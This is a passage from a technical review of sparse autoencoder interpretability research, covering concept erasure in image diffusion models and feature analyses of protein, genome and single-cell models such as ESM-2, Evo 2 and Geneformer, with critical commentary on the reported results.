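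Interventions gave stronger evidence. The group tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, which worked early in generation but failed in the middle and at the end. In one middle-stage attempt, raising the book features in a corner turned a teacup there into a book, while the original book stayed in place. Applying features for a cartoon look early rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon. Applying them in the middle changed the style but kept the layout, and applying them at the end altered only fine texture. This order, with composition before style, resembles the one Surkov and colleagues proposed for the blocks of SDXL Turbo.

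### Can one dictionary serve every step?

The transfer from one-step Turbo to SDXL suggests that a single dictionary can describe many steps. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained one autoencoder on activations from all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that it still worked when generation took 100 steps. But a feature in a shared dictionary may not have the same effect at every step. The interventions by Tinaz and colleagues suggest that timing matters a great deal, although they used a different dictionary at each stage and could match features across stages only by name.

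Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, treated the whole sequence of activations at one position as a single input. The obvious way to do this is to join the activations end to end, but neighbouring steps are very similar. If a dog's ear appears at the third of six sampled steps and stays, a feature for it has to cover steps three to six, which obscures when it appeared. The group therefore fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the one before and kept only the error:

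rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation at sampled step i, and Wᵢ and bᵢ come from the fit. If the ear persists in a predictable way, it now shows up only in r₃. The autoencoder takes in the first activation and all the later errors. Its features explained 31% of the variance in those errors, compared with 18% for an autoencoder trained on the joined activations, but it explained less of the activations themselves (47% against 58%). About 59% of its features changed mostly within a single interval between sampled steps, compared with 37% for the other autoencoder. Because the encoder needs activations from the whole process, the design is better suited to studying how a picture formed than to live monitoring.

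*SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary across several blocks as well as all time steps. Another option, used in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), is to apply the autoencoder to the text encoder, which processes the prompt once before denoising starts. This avoids having to account for time steps, but the features describe the words of the prompt instead of places in the picture.

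### Removing concepts

SAeUron's purpose was to stop a generator from producing unwanted content, such as pornography or imitations of living artists. Most earlier methods fine-tune the model's weights for this. Cywiński and Deja left the weights alone and suppressed features during generation. To choose which ones, they scored every feature i for a concept c:

scoreᵢ = mᵢ(c)/Σⱼmⱼ(c) − mᵢ(other)/Σⱼmⱼ(other)

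Here mᵢ(c) is the feature's average strength on pictures with the concept, and mᵢ(other) is its average strength on other pictures. A feature that accounts for 6% of all feature activity in pictures of dogs and 1% elsewhere scores 0.05. The researchers scored features separately at each time step and selected an average of about two per object. Whenever a selected feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies its strength by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept.

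They tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. A classifier checks how often the unwanted concept has disappeared and how often the other styles and objects are still recognisable. The second check is needed because a method could remove the concept by ruining every picture. The table uses the scores in Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, which introduced a successor called SAEParate. "Rest kept" is the average of the benchmark's two scores for the other styles and objects.

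| Method | What it changes | Style removed | Rest kept | Object removed | Rest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights, by fine-tuning | 98.6% | 87.5% | 92.2% | 50.0% |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights, by a formula | 98.4% | 54.0% | 94.3% | 37.0% |
| SalUn | Selected weights, by fine-tuning | 86.3% | 92.7% | 86.9% | 98.0% |
| SAeUron | Activations | 95.8% | 99.3% | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| SAEParate | Activations | 99.6% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

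SAeUron had the best balance on styles when it appeared, but SalUn was better on objects. The January 2025 version of the SAeUron paper gives different figures for objects, with 84.2% removed and 83.4% of the rest kept, but SalUn's results are still better. The test also suited SAeUron because Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoders on prompts that named the benchmark's own objects and styles. They report lower accuracy on concepts left out of training.

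A harder task is to remove one combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. SAeUron removed 63% of the targets, but only 17% of the pictures that should have kept the style did. Kim, Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that several concepts share. They train the autoencoder with concept labels, so that pictures of the same concept get similar codes and pictures of different concepts get different ones. This raised the two figures to 94% and 93%. *SAEmnesia* (2025) had already used labels to tie each concept to its own feature. Both methods work better partly because people name the concepts in advance, as they do for a probe.

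Further variants followed in 2026, including *PEAK* and *Concept Acupuncturist* for pictures and *EraseSAE* for video. Suppressing features can also damage the picture. A 2026 study by Enrico Cassano and colleagues, cited in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), found that features are good at locating a concept but that editing them directly can produce unnatural activations and visible flaws.

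### Whether removed concepts can return

A method like SAeUron leaves the concept in the model's weights, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the autoencoder. The method can protect a service that a company hosts, but it offers little protection once people can download the weights.

Users of a hosted service can still try to get around the block. Cywiński and Deja tested their method with prompts designed to bring removed concepts back and saw only a minimal drop in performance, while methods that change the weights did much worse. Kim, Jung and colleagues report that SAEParate also withstands attempts to restore removed concepts. Both teams were testing methods they had developed themselves.

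Changing the weights does not guarantee that a concept is removed either. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between making a concept less likely to appear and interfering with how the model is guided towards it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts removed with ESD and UCE often came back after a little further training.

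Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to audit six methods that remove concepts by editing a model's weights. They compared features in the original and edited models, then tested whether intervening on the edited model's activations could bring a concept back. In 40 of 67 combinations of concept and method, an automatic detector found the concept more often than in a random control. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles and copyrighted material in only 14 of 39. These totals are probably too high, because the group counted the better of two set-ups for each combination and had already looked at some of the test scenes. In a new test with settings fixed beforehand, cats returned in 7 of 48 pictures and in none of the controls, below the group's threshold for recovery. The intervention also carries information from the original model, so the cats' return does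 not prove that the edited model had kept the concept.

### Is this a safety application?

Blocking sexual or violent pictures is a safety measure in the everyday sense and prevents harm. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited this use as an encouraging sign for sparse autoencoders in its otherwise negative March 2025 report. Cywiński and Deja warn that people could also use the same features to promote harmful content.

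Blocking unwanted images is much easier than the problem that led safety researchers to sparse autoencoders. An unwanted image is visible in the output, and the operator knows in advance what to block, so an ordinary classifier can check the result. Deception may leave no visible sign, and safety researchers also hoped to find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Good scores on UnlearnCanvas are little evidence that sparse autoencoders can do either.

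The audit by Shi and colleagues comes closer to the original aim, which was to look inside a model because tests of its behaviour cannot rule out misbehaviour. Researchers face a smaller version of this problem when an image generator no longer draws cats in response to ordinary prompts, since it may still be able to draw them. But they can compare the generator with the original model, and they can see when it draws cats again.

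## Protein models, from December 2024

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of about 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape. A protein language model treats the chain as a sentence and each amino acid as a token. Most of this research uses ESM-2, which comes in several sizes and learned by filling in masked amino acids in natural sequences. The training included no information about shape or function, but biologists use ESM-2's activations to predict both. A related model, ESMFold, predicts a protein's structure from the activations of the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2.

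Protein sequences are much harder for people to read than text or pictures, so looking at a feature's top examples helps less. But biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts compile by hand, marks which amino acids bind a metal, for example, or belong to a domain (a stretch of the chain that folds and works as a unit). If a feature is active at the positions that curators marked as a zinc finger, that is independent evidence of what it responds to. The Arabic-script check by Bricken and colleagues worked the same way for one concept, but Swiss-Prot covers hundreds, all chosen without autoencoders in mind.

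### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters and six layers with 320 numbers per activation. They used 5 million proteins for training and gave each layer a dictionary of 10,240 features. They then compared these features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts in 50,000 proteins, using half of the proteins to find matches and the other half to confirm them.

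Features are often much narrower than the annotations. One feature responds to just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision P, the share of its active positions that carry the label, is 1. Its recall R, the share of labelled positions that it finds, is only 0.011. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

This feature would score about 0.02, although it recognises the domain every time. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall and F1 score to 1. The rule is generous to features for long domains, because one correct position out of several hundred counts as finding the domain. Simon and Zou counted a feature as matched if its F1 score was above 0.5 in both halves of the data.

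In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, and they covered up to 143 different concepts. For single neurons, the highest counts were 46 matches and 15 concepts. Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference because each layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. About 25% of the features matched, against 14% of the neurons. The wider range of concepts is better evidence for superposition, though having more features also makes it easier to cover more concepts. Simon and Zou also trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that best matched Swiss-Prot.

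As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the original matches depend on what ESM-2 had learned. But hundreds of the new features each responded to a single kind of amino acid, so a feature can look interpretable even when the model has learned nothing.

Fewer than 20% of features matched Swiss-Prot concepts. To label other features, Simon and Zou used the describe-and-predict test with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. Claude predicted only each protein's highest activation and could see the protein's database entry, so a description that named the right protein family could score well without explaining which part of the protein activated the feature.

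### Missing labels and steering

Some of the features' apparent mistakes were missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in certain enzymes. Only one protein that strongly activated it lacked the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif in that protein. A second feature indicated an unlabelled peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also lists. Simon and Zou used a third feature to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but these still need testing.

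Reviewers on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, asked whether BLAST would also have found the missing labels. BLAST is the standard tool for finding similar sequences, and biologists routinely use it to copy labels from one protein to its relatives. The objection is serious because InterPro's entries show that other methods had already found both the motif and the domain, so finding them did not require an autoencoder.

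The reviewers also wanted a harder test of steering. Simon and Zou had used three features that respond to glycine at every third position, a pattern typical of collagen. When they raised these features at one glycine in a short sequence, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a masked position three places along. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers raised them. The periodic features therefore carry information about spacing, but the pattern is simple enough to write down without a model.

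The reviewers asked why Simon and Zou had studied only the smallest ESM-2. A revised version of *InterPLM* added the model with 650 million parameters, which captured substantially more concepts, and the work later appeared in *Nature Methods*. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for a still larger protein model, with 6 billion parameters. GPT-5 described every feature, but as with CLIP-Dissect, having a description does not mean that a feature represents a clear concept.

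### Protein families or general biology?

A protein family is a group of proteins with a common ancestor. If most features detect families, the model may rely largely on memorised sequences of related proteins, and biologists may learn little from its features that they could not learn from BLAST. Features for general properties, such as a buried helix, could be more informative about an unfamiliar protein.

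In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found many family-specific features and many general ones in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. One feature responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases and only weakly to similar helices elsewhere. Another responds to disordered stretches, which have no fixed shape, in proteins of many families. The group called a feature family-specific if its activity could identify members of one family with an F1 score above 0.7. Such features were most common in the early-to-middle layers. They also became more common when the group allowed fewer active features per amino acid or enlarged the dictionary, so the balance between family-specific and general features depends partly on the autoencoder's settings.

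Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) emphasised protein families more in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to MIT News, they expanded activations of 480 numbers to about 20,000 features and had Claude name them. Protein family and functions such as metabolic processes were among the properties that features most often encoded. Claude worked with information about whole proteins, which probably favoured such names over names for a particular bond or helix. The researchers also used transcoders, a variant that follows how information changes from one layer to the next (*Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, The Scientist).

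Simon and Zou's results fit either account. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched the same label, a barrel-shaped part of certain bacterial receptors. One was almost perfectly specific to those receptors, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with scores of 0.79 and 0.61, also responded to similar barrels in other proteins. The three groups used different models, labels and thresholds, so their results don't settle how much of what ESM-2 learned concerns protein families.

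*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) examined the effect of model size. Using Simon and Zou's scoring method, it matched 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, but only 72 or 95 in the smallest model, depending on the autoencoder's design. Most of the gain was in protein domains, where the scoring is generous. Outside domains, the large model matched 38 to 40 of 220 concepts and the small one 22 or 23. Simon and Zou had matched up to 143 of 433 concepts in the same small model, perhaps partly because they chose among 20 autoencoders. Counts of matched concepts are therefore hard to compare across papers.

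*ProtSAE* (2025) uses the annotations earlier, during training, to push features towards known concepts, much as SAEmnesia does for image generators. This may produce cleaner features, but a match with the same annotations is then no longer independent evidence of what the original model had learned.

### From sequence to structure

Parsan and colleagues studied ESM-2, the model behind ESMFold, so they could also test features on predicted protein structures. ESMFold normally uses all of ESM-2's layers, but their autoencoder rebuilds only one, so they blanked out every layer except the last. They then measured the typical distance between matching atoms in the predicted and experimental structures. The distance was 2.9 ångströms with the last layer's original activations, 3.2 with the rebuilt ones and 15.1 with every layer blanked out. The autoencoder therefore kept most of the information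 ESMFold needs. The test covered 17 proteins and excluded those that ESMFold already predicted badly.

They then suppressed a feature for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, while ESMFold predicted the structure of myoglobin. The area exposed to water grew by 31.5%. Four randomly chosen features had almost no effect on this area, so simply disturbing the model did not cause the growth. But raising the hydrophobicity feature did not shrink the exposed area, which barely changed at moderate strengths and grew by 16% at the highest. The predicted structure also changed when ESMFold still had myoglobin's true sequence, so the experiment reveals something about ESMFold and nothing about real myoglobin. Parsan and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe or a smaller model might have produced the same effect.

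Their work stopped at the input to ESMFold's folding network. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) extends the method into that network, which holds one set of vectors for single amino acids and another for pairs. It classes 91% of the pair representation as geometric, while the single-amino-acid vectors mostly keep the information they receive from ESM-2. *FoldSAE* (2025) applies the method to RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that designs protein shapes, and uses it to steer how much of a design forms helices or strands and how much of its backbone is exposed.

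### Do the features improve predictions?

Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on ESM-2's activations and on the autoencoder's features to predict four properties. The two sets of probes performed similarly, except that the feature probes were consistently better at identifying helices and strands. The advantage of the feature probes was that people could interpret them. Among the strongest features for proteins that enter the cell nucleus was one for a known signal that directs proteins there, made up of two clusters of positively charged amino acids with a linker of variable length between them. If biologists hadn't already known about this signal, they could have used the probe to form a good hypothesis to test. For heat resistance, the probe relied mostly on how much of each amino acid a protein contained, which is useful to know but doesn't require a sophisticated model.

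Sparse features might have a larger advantage when measurements are scarce, because a predictor could then rely on a few relevant features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) tested this with six existing sets of laboratory measurements on five proteins. Each set records how well thousands of mutated versions of a protein work. For each set, the researchers adapted ESM-2 to related sequences, trained an autoencoder and fitted a linear model to between 8 and 384 of the measurements. The table averages their results across the six sets for randomly chosen test variants. A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the variants in the right order.

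| Measurements used | Autoencoder features | ESM-2 activations | ESM-2 output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The features did slightly better than the activations at every size. With 24 measurements, two-thirds of their lead came from green fluorescent protein, where the correlation was 0.38 for the features and 0.26 for the activations. ESM-2's output scores reached 0.43 on that protein. Across all the group's tests, including harder ones with unfamiliar kinds of mutation, the features did better 58% of the time.

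Tsui and colleagues also used the features to design variants. They raised the features that best predicted function, used ESM-2 to propose mutations and kept 50 designs for each set of measurements. The best steered design beat the best design from either ESM-2 baseline in five of the six sets. For most sets, a network trained on the measurements estimated how well the designs would work. One set contained measured values for every possible variant at four positions, so the group could look up the designs' scores. In that set, the best steered design scored 3.89 and the best from each ESM-2 baseline scored 1.69, but the best of 50 random variants scored 3.61. The steered designs had a clearer lead over the random variants on average, scoring 0.67 against 0.33. Much of the reported advantage over the ESM-2 baselines therefore reflects how weak those baselines were. The group made no new proteins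 and says that its designs still need laboratory tests.

### Explaining and designing mutations

Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, reused the InterPLM code to study nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. They fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 on the melting temperatures of 522 nanobodies and tested it on 147 others. Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured temperatures from 0.695 to 0.780. Predicting from the autoencoder's features instead gave 0.787, but the difference from 0.780 is far too small to matter with so few test cases. Here too, the features were mainly useful for explaining the predictions.

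Several features that pointed to a high melting temperature responded to parts of the protein known to stabilise it, including a cysteine that forms a bond across the protein. This differs from the amino-acid counts that Adams and colleagues found, probably because nanobodies share one basic shape and the model had been fine-tuned on their stability. Other features pointed to possible new stabilising mutations. The group checked nine mutations with a physics simulation, and the direction of the change matched the feature-based prediction in eight. The sizes of the changes matched less well. For one nanobody, the mutation with the largest predicted benefit ranked last of three in the simulation. The group did no laboratory tests, and several of the most influential features were hard to interpret.

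*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses existing laboratory data to explain why mutations do harm. The researchers first matched features to annotations such as "ATP binding site", then counted the positions where a mutation reduced a feature's activity. The more positions a mutation affected, the more function the protein had lost. In five sets of measurements on kinases, a large group of enzymes, the affected positions clustered in a region biologists already knew was essential. The abstract gives no comparison with a simpler predictor, such as ESM-2's own output scores, so the result is better evidence for the explanation than for a gain in accuracy.

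Enzyme designers have used features to change a model's output as well as to interpret it. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, from a 2025 ICML workshop, reports that fixing or removing selected features while a model generated new sequences raised the enzymes' predicted activity. The abstract doesn't give the size of the increase or any measured activity. The paper also compares a model before and after three rounds of reinforcement learning, to find the amino acids most closely linked to higher predicted binding strength.

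More recently, *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) made features the goal of training, rewarding a model for generating disordered regions that activate a chosen set of them. The trained model can activate tens of these features at once and outperforms both steering and ordinary fine-tuning on the study's design tasks. The autoencoder that scores the sequences stays fixed, so the model cannot increase its reward by changing what the features mean. The model could still learn to generate sequences that activate the features but lack the function biologists associate with them, and only a laboratory test could rule that out.

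## Genome and single-cell models, from 2025

Some models work on DNA. They treat a genome much as ESM-2 treats a protein, but the alphabet has only four letters, called bases. Only a small part of the human genome codes for proteins. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, announced one such model, Evo 2, in February 2025. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next base in about 9 trillion bases of DNA from all domains of life. Arc worked with Goodfire, an interpretability company, to train sparse autoencoders on the model.

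### Finding features in Evo 2

Goodfire trained autoencoders on several layers of the smaller version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). It concentrated on layer 26 because the features there looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Each activation consists of 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary has 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 are active at each base.

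*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared Evo 2's features with its raw activations on 55 kinds of human genome annotation. The features were more interpretable for 42 of them, and for 26 they reached an F1 score above 0.7. Features from intermediate layers did particularly well, so layer 26 may not have been the best choice.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, started from known concepts and looked for features that matched them. One search concerned exons, the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when it cuts out the introns between them. The group ranked features on 50 stretches of human chromosome 1 by this score:

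score = Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength at base i, and mᵢ is 1 if the base has the label and 0 if not. Activity on a labelled base adds to the score, and activity on any other base subtracts three times as much. A feature therefore gets a positive score only if more than three-quarters of its activity falls on labelled bases. The search found features for coding regions, introns, and the starts and ends of exons.

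The group then measured how accurate these features were on 1,000 human genes. For the exon-start feature, it counted the first 25 bases of each exon as correct, a window it chose to match where the feature was active. This makes the feature look more accurate than a window fixed in advance would. The group also applied the exon features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, which was not in Evo 2's training data. The features followed the gene's structure, but this was not a hard test of generalisation because the training data included the African elephant, a close relative.

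A feature for mutations has better support, because the researchers tested it by changing the DNA. A cell translates coding DNA three bases at a time, so deleting one base changes how all the later bases are read, an error called a frameshift. The researchers introduced mutations into human genes and found three features that responded to frameshifts and premature stop signals but not to milder changes. They chose one that became active just after the damage and measured its accuracy on 500 new sequences.

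The best-known feature responds to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. To find it, the group examined 100 bacterial genomes and picked the feature that was most active in regions the program geNomad had marked as viral, compared with the surrounding DNA. In *E. coli*, the feature was active on known prophages. It was also active on CRISPR spacers, snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections.

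When the researchers scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. But scrambled spacers are no longer viral DNA, so the feature must have been responding to the DNA around them. The name "prophage feature" is therefore only roughly right, and using the feature to detect prophages would produce false positives at spacers.

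Goodfire also hoped to steer Evo 2, which would be especially useful because nobody can give a DNA model instructions in words. In 2025 it reported only early signs of success and said steering Evo 2 was much harder than steering a language model. Brixi and colleagues designed DNA by guiding Evo 2 with separate predictive models and a search over candidate sequences, then confirmed the DNA's behaviour in the laboratory.

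### Outside tests

Genomics research often uses striking examples as evidence. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that interpret machine-learning models in genomics. About 86% used only one interpretation method, most reported one to three successes, and 2.81% checked their interpretations with laboratory experiments. The survey covers all kinds of interpretation, and sparse autoencoders are a small and recent part of what it covers.

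The Evo 2 autoencoder, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, is public, so other groups can test its features. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the prophage feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It activated cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated mainly in the wrong places.

The group scored each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The feature scored 0.636 after the group smoothed the signal and merged nearby hits, and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The feature's score is good for a single feature, though Brixi and colleagues had also used labels to pick it. The best conventional tool was geNomad, whose annotations they had used to find the feature, and it scored about 0.79.

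Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to other DNA models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared 8,192 features from the small model HyenaDNA with known binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. *Decode-gLM* (2025) found features for more than 100 functional annotations in Nucleotide Transformer, and *Hidden State Genomics* (2026) trained autoencoders on all 24 layers of a later version of that model.

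### Separating real variants from errors

A more practical test concerns structural variants, which are insertions or deletions of at least 50 bases. Programs that look for them in sequencing data also report many that don't exist. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) compared ways of removing these errors from the output of one such program, Sniffles2. It used the genomes of two people, which other researchers had already mapped carefully.

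One method was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on 15 ordinary measurements such as the number of DNA reads that support a variant. For another method, the group trained a new autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2 and identified features that were more common among false variants. This method rejected any variant that activated too many of those features. The group also trained neural networks on the features.

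The random forest's test set included variants located with two versions of the human reference genome, while the autoencoder's included only those located with the newer version, GRCh38. The table therefore gives each set its own baseline, the F1 score for accepting every variant. The GRCh38 baseline is calculated from the study's counts of true and false variants.

| Method | Data | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
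| Accept everything | Both references | 93.8% |
| Random forest on 15 measurements | Both references | 95.7% |
| Accept everything | GRCh38 only | 93.5% |
| Threshold on autoencoder features | GRCh38 only | 91.1% |
| Neural network on autoencoder features | GRCh38 only | 92.4% |

The random forest removed 46.8% of the false variants and lost only 1.6% of the true ones. Both methods based on the autoencoder scored below their baseline, so there is no sign that they improved on using no filter. The 91.1% is also puzzling, because the researchers tried every threshold and kept the best score. The most lenient threshold would have rejected almost nothing, so the best score should have been at least close to 93.5%. The researchers may have calculated the 91.1% on a sample with a larger share of false variants.

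The autoencoder also had much less information. Evo 2 received only the reference sequence around each variant and none of the reads from the person's own DNA, yet the number of supporting reads was the measurement that best separated true variants from false ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the autoencoder represents the information in Evo 2's activations. A linear probe on the same activations would have been a fairer comparison.

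The features were more useful for description. One responded to deletions of Alu elements, which are sequences about 300 bases long that occur over a million times in the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped an annotated Alu element, and the variants had a median length of 319 bases. The autoencoder learned this feature without labels for Alu elements, but biologists can already detect them. The annotations came from RepeatMasker, a standard program that finds such repeats directly from the sequence. Other features responded to insertions, to variants on the X chromosome or only to false variants.

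### Alzheimer's disease and inherited variants

Goodfire's best-known medical result concerns Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA and its methyl groups, chemical tags that help control genes. The training data included the short DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used the model's activations to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

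Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company investigated what the classifier relied on. Linear probes showed that Pleiades's last layer held information about methylation and fragment length. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect disease, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

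Goodfire next built a simple classifier that used fragment lengths directly, without Pleiades or the autoencoder. Goodfire calculated seven length statistics for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that most consistently helped in the training group. It then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study and measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

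| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to show that fragment length is better than methylation. The classifier that used all three kinds of measurement scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a signal caused by how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably also disappear in a different dataset, although the collection problem would have had to affect both Alzheimer's studies. Goodfire says that fragment length might reflect such a confounder instead of the disease.

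No outside researchers appear to have confirmed the biomarker yet, though Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it presents Prima Mente's work on its website as a customer story. Even so, this is a good example of how an autoencoder can help science without being part of the final tool. It led to a hypothesis that other researchers can test with ordinary measurements of DNA fragments.

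Goodfire, which had trained Evo 2's sparse autoencoder, chose supervised probes for a later project with the Mayo Clinic, where it had plenty of labels and a clear prediction to make. *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe trained on Evo 2's activations to predict which inherited variants cause disease. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-base variants from ClinVar, a public database. Further probes estimated which biological functions each variant disrupts, and a language model turned their output into written explanations. Goodfire mentions sparse autoencoders only as a possible addition, to look for mechanisms that nobody has named.

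### An atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

Single-cell models work with gene activity instead of DNA sequence. Laboratories can measure the activity of thousands of genes in one cell, and a single-cell model treats the cell as a sentence and each gene as a token. Geneformer receives genes ranked by relative activity, and scGPT receives the activity levels themselves. Each was trained on at least 30 million cells.

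In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of both models. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they shared more entries than expected in any of five biological databases. Some features matched known processes such as cell division and DNA repair.

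| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers per activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer (four times as many) | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Features in all layers | 82,944 | 24,576 |
| Dead features | 419 | 49 |
| Features in the atlas | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Share matched to a database | 52.4% | 31.0% |

The table shows that the size of the atlas depends mostly on the chosen dictionary width. Kendiukhov made each dictionary four times as wide as the activation, and almost no features died. At eight times the width, the atlas might have been nearly twice as large. The number of features therefore doesn't measure how many concepts Geneformer has learned.

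Kendiukhov nevertheless concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. That ratio counts the features from 18 layers but the dimensions of only one. All the layers together have 20,736 dimensions, which lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1, the ratio he chose when setting the autoencoders' width. Nearly half the features also matched no database, so it is unclear whether they are biological concepts.

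His claim that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible to SVD" has a similar problem. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is closely related to principal component analysis and finds the directions along which activations vary most. Kendiukhov took the top 50 directions in each layer and counted a feature as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with at least one of them (1 means the same direction, and 0 means at right angles). Only 189 features met this threshold.

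Practically every random direction would also count as invisible. In 1,152 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed axis has a standard deviation of 1/√1,152, or about 0.03, so a cosine of 0.7 is nearly 24 standard deviations from zero.

Most features had to fail this test because there are so many of them. The squared cosines between one feature's direction and a full set of 1,152 axes add up to 1, so those for all 4,608 features add up to 4,608, an average of 4 per axis. Each visible feature contributes at least 0.49 to the total for the axis it matches. If the features are spread evenly, as Kendiukhov says they nearly are, each axis can match at most eight features, and the 50 axes can match at most 400. At least 91% of the features would then be invisible, whatever they represented.

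The comparison shows only that these features are not among the 50 main axes of variation. Linear methods can still capture them, since the full set of 1,152 axes can describe any direction exactly and a linear probe can find any direction if it has suitable labels. The invisible features matched databases more often than the visible ones (52.5% versus 14.3%).

### Do the models know which genes control others?

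Genes can be active together without one controlling the other. Genes for cell division, for example, all become more active when a cell divides. To test whether Geneformer had learned which genes control others, Kendiukhov used experiments in which CRISPR interference turned down a chosen gene in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. If Geneformer represents what a transcription factor controls, turning down that factor should change features linked to its known target genes.

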